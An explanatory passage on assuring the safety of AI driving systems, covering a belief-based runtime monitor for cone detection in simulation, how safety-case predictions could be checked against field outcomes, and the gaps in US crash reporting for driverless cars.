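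In simulated driving, the monitor processes camera frames in groups of ten. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half the cones within a set distance. The method first adds the ten results to the earlier evidence, as in ordinary counting. It then moves some belief to disbelief, in proportion to the violations.

Suppose two of the ten frames are violations. Ordinary counting would leave belief at about 0.955, because ten frames are few compared with 2,440 cones. The disbelief for this window is 2/12. If the penalty reduces belief by that share, belief falls to about 0.80. If the test results are the only earlier evidence, recovery would then take nearly 9,000 clean frames, or about 15 minutes at ten frames a second.

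Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose this behaviour so that violations would have an immediate effect. As a result, the belief figure works better as an alarm, and they suggest that operators use it to trigger human oversight or further data collection. It no longer estimates how often the network finds cones or how likely the claim is to be true.

The published monitor counts a frame with no cones in range as a success, so an hour on an empty road would increase belief that the network detects cones. Leaving those frames out would fix this. A harder problem is that the simulator provides the position of every cone, while a real car would need another source of ground truth. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, although bad lighting can last for many of them. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues demonstrated the method on a few simulated scenes and did not test whether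 a fall in belief predicts accidents.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Field records could also show whether assurance methods work. Researchers would need many safety cases with predictions recorded before release, including the expected failure rate, the confidence in it, the software version and the conditions of use. They would then need to know how much each system was used and every failure that counted against the claim. They would also have to include systems that companies withdrew, since studying only the surviving systems would make the methods look too good.

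If assessors claim 95 percent confidence but only 90 percent of their claims are true, researchers would need roughly 150 cases to have an 80 percent chance of discovering this. Each case would also need enough hours of use to show whether its claim is true, which is impossible when the claim is a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

Pooling predictions from many systems helps researchers check claims about rare failures. Suppose the safety cases for 200 systems each predict a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in the first year. If the predictions are right and the systems fail independently, about two will fail, and the chance of eight or more failing is only about 0.1 percent. If eight or more did fail, researchers could conclude that the predictions were too optimistic as a group, even though no single failure proves its own prediction wrong.

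Current incident reports supply only part of the evidence needed to check the claim against operation. California has required companies testing driverless cars to report crashes since 2014, and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required reports nationally since 2021. But IIHS points out that companies do not have to report how many miles they drive, or whether a human was driving. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates. Pan, Hong and Xie found the same gap in records of AI failures more generally.

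The national reports are also hard to use. IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicates, then discard about a quarter of the remaining reports because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no crash had occurred. The regulator changed the threshold for minor damage in 2025, which makes comparisons over time harder. The reports give only the worst injury in each crash, so researchers cannot count the people hurt. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the reporting system was not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

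Waymo presents its road record as a check on its safety case after release, but it compares that record with that of human drivers. To test the safety case, an outsider would need the crash rates Waymo predicted for each release before deployment, which even better crash reports would not include.
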